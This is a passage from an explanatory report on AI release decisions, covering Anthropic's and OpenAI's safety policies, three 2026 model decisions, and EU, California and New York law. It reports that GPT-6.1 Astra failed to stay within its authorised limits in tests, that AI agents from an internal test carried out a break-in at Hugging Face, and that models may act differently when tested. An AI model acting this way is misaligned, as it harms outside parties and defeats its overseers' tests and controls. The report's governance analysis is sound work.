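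The argument is stronger for misuse by determined attackers, who need only one model without safeguards, than for harm that grows with the number of users. Suppose a model without safeguards gives dangerous medical advice to 1 in 100,000 users a year, and a company with 10 million users removes its safeguards because a small rival has none. About 100 more people a year would then get dangerous advice, however bad the rival's model is. Attackers might also combine two models to do things that neither could do alone.

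Williams and colleagues add that a company usually can't see enough of a rival's model to judge its abilities and safeguards. If the company overrates the abilities or underrates the safeguards, it may lower its own protections without good reason. Other companies might then do the same, and a series of small increases in risk could add up to a large one.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate its own plans from the stronger protections it recommends for all developers. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

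An appendix to the current policy is a small scenario table. All three scenarios depend on evidence about competitors:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has or will soon have a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- **Competitors have strong protections.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are as good.
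- **One competitor has a better protection.** If Anthropic could match it at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay.

The table has no row for a close competitor with weak protections, which is the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for changing the policy. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but doesn't commit to doing so. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report that justifies the decision.

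Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months that explains whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. Its account of absolute risk must include the risks that other developers create, so readers can see when it relies on a comparison with those developers. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to assess the risks and benefits of release options it rejected.

### Three decisions in 2026

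#### Claude Mythos Preview

Landolt and colleagues modelled the April release of Claude Mythos Preview. The release was part of Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme meant to let selected partners find and fix software flaws before attackers had a similar model.

The thresholds in Anthropic's policy don't explain the choice between vetted access and a paid API. The July version has no threshold for hacking, and its change log doesn't record the removal of one after April. According to METR, an earlier version covered hacking. Anthropic says the policy covers only catastrophic risks and that the company deals with other concerns elsewhere. The policy also contains no probability or expected harm that could have settled the choice.

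A scenario table would have suited this decision because the main unknown was how soon attackers would get a substitute for the model. The table could have shown how long a head start the partners needed and how many defenders outside the programme would have lacked access to the model.

#### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI followed its written thresholds more closely when deciding about its GPT-6 Astra model. As a first step, it announced on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking abilities. It based this on a few days of internal tests and on experts' assessments.

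OpenAI then treated the model as if it had reached the threshold. According to its 18 August statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company therefore paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold, and stopped many tasks involving Astra until they met a stricter security standard. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitored.

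"Cannot rule out" is a cautious standard of evidence, which makes sense if missing a danger would do much more harm than a false alarm. Suppose precautions impose a loss of 1 unit and prevent a loss of 50 units if the model is Critical. They are then worth taking whenever the probability that the model is Critical is above 2 per cent. OpenAI didn't publish such a calculation, and its August statement contains no probability and no comparison of ways to release the model.

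On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI concluded from further tests that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a model that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company began releasing Astra that month with its most advanced hacking features restricted. This form of release resembles the filtered API in Anterola and colleagues' model, combined with vetted access to the restricted features.

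The Critical level requires protections during development, so OpenAI couldn't meet its own rule just by keeping the model in-house. The break-in at Hugging Face in July had shown the need for such protections, because AI agents from an internal test carried it out. An analyst who enters zero harm for withholding a model would miss this kind of damage.

#### GPT-6.1 Astra

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) confirmed that the company had held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

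A capability threshold is a poor tool for this problem because it measures what a model can do, and the concern was what the model tended to do. Developers can at least measure a tendency as a frequency. If a model stays within its limits in all of 1,000 test tasks, its true failure rate is probably below about 0.3 per cent. That would still allow up to 3,000 failures a day in a service that completes a million tasks daily. The real figure could be higher, since a model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested.

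OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. It has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. A safety case can include scenarios, probabilities or both. But reviewers can't judge whether it succeeds without knowing what the company means by "acceptable", and Stelling and colleagues found that this information was missing.

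### Proposals for shared limits

In late 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed applying a similar rule to every developer, according to InfoCom's Greek news report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (December 2026). They want common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and a company would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Shared limits would reduce the pressure to match a careless rival, because careful companies wouldn't fall behind, but the proposal leaves open who would enforce them.

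OpenAI favours defining the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories can't easily compare their scores and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity is also a less direct indicator of potential harm than a hacking test. Koessler and colleagues recommended using the amount of training compute only as a first filter because it is also an indirect indicator, and perplexity is probably best used the same way.

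InfoCom reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks and described the delay as unrelated to any safety incident. Choices like this come before any release decision and affect how much time a developer has to compare its options.

### What the law requires

In Europe, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories must write scenarios for each serious risk they identify and estimate its probability and severity. They can give these estimates in words, such as "unlikely" and "high impact", instead of numbers. They must also define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached.

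California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It doesn't give a probability at which a risk becomes "material", so developers have to judge for themselves whether, for example, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 billion incident, which has an expected cost of $1 million, is material.

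California's definition also excludes information available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the type of general-purpose AI model the law covers. A developer can therefore cite a textbook as a substitute but not a rival's chatbot. This rule is stricter than the competitor clauses in several company policies.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 banned the release of any model that would create an unreasonable risk of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Amendments have since brought the act closer to California's law.

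| Rule | Scenarios | Estimate of likelihood | Harm figure | Comparison of release options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Required for each identified risk | Required, but can be in words | None | Not required |
| California SB 53 | Not required by name | No numerical estimate required | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion, in one incident | Not required |
| New York RAISE Act, June 2025 version | Not required by name | "Unreasonable risk", with no number | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | Not required |

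OpenAI's figure for severe harm is more than 100 times the dollar amount in the Californian law, so a model could pose a catastrophic risk under the law without posing a severe one under the company's policy. OpenAI handles the difference in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which applies its policy to the Californian and European rules. The framework also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, which aren't among the three areas in the main policy. Legal requirements have therefore already made OpenAI consider a wider set of scenarios in public.

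Penalties give developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague. Stelling and colleagues note that a Californian developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it isn't clear what counts as a violation. Outsiders can measure whether a company has kept a promise to block 99 per cent of attempts to trick its model, but they can't easily do so if it has only promised "appropriate" safeguards.

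The European code comes closest to dealing with release options. Its examples of safety measures include limiting an API to vetted users, widening access gradually and not publishing the weights at first. But it treats restricted access only as a way to reduce the harm a model could do. A signatory that chooses vetted access doesn't have to estimate what would have happened with a public API or open weights, or how much harm defenders outside the programme could have prevented.
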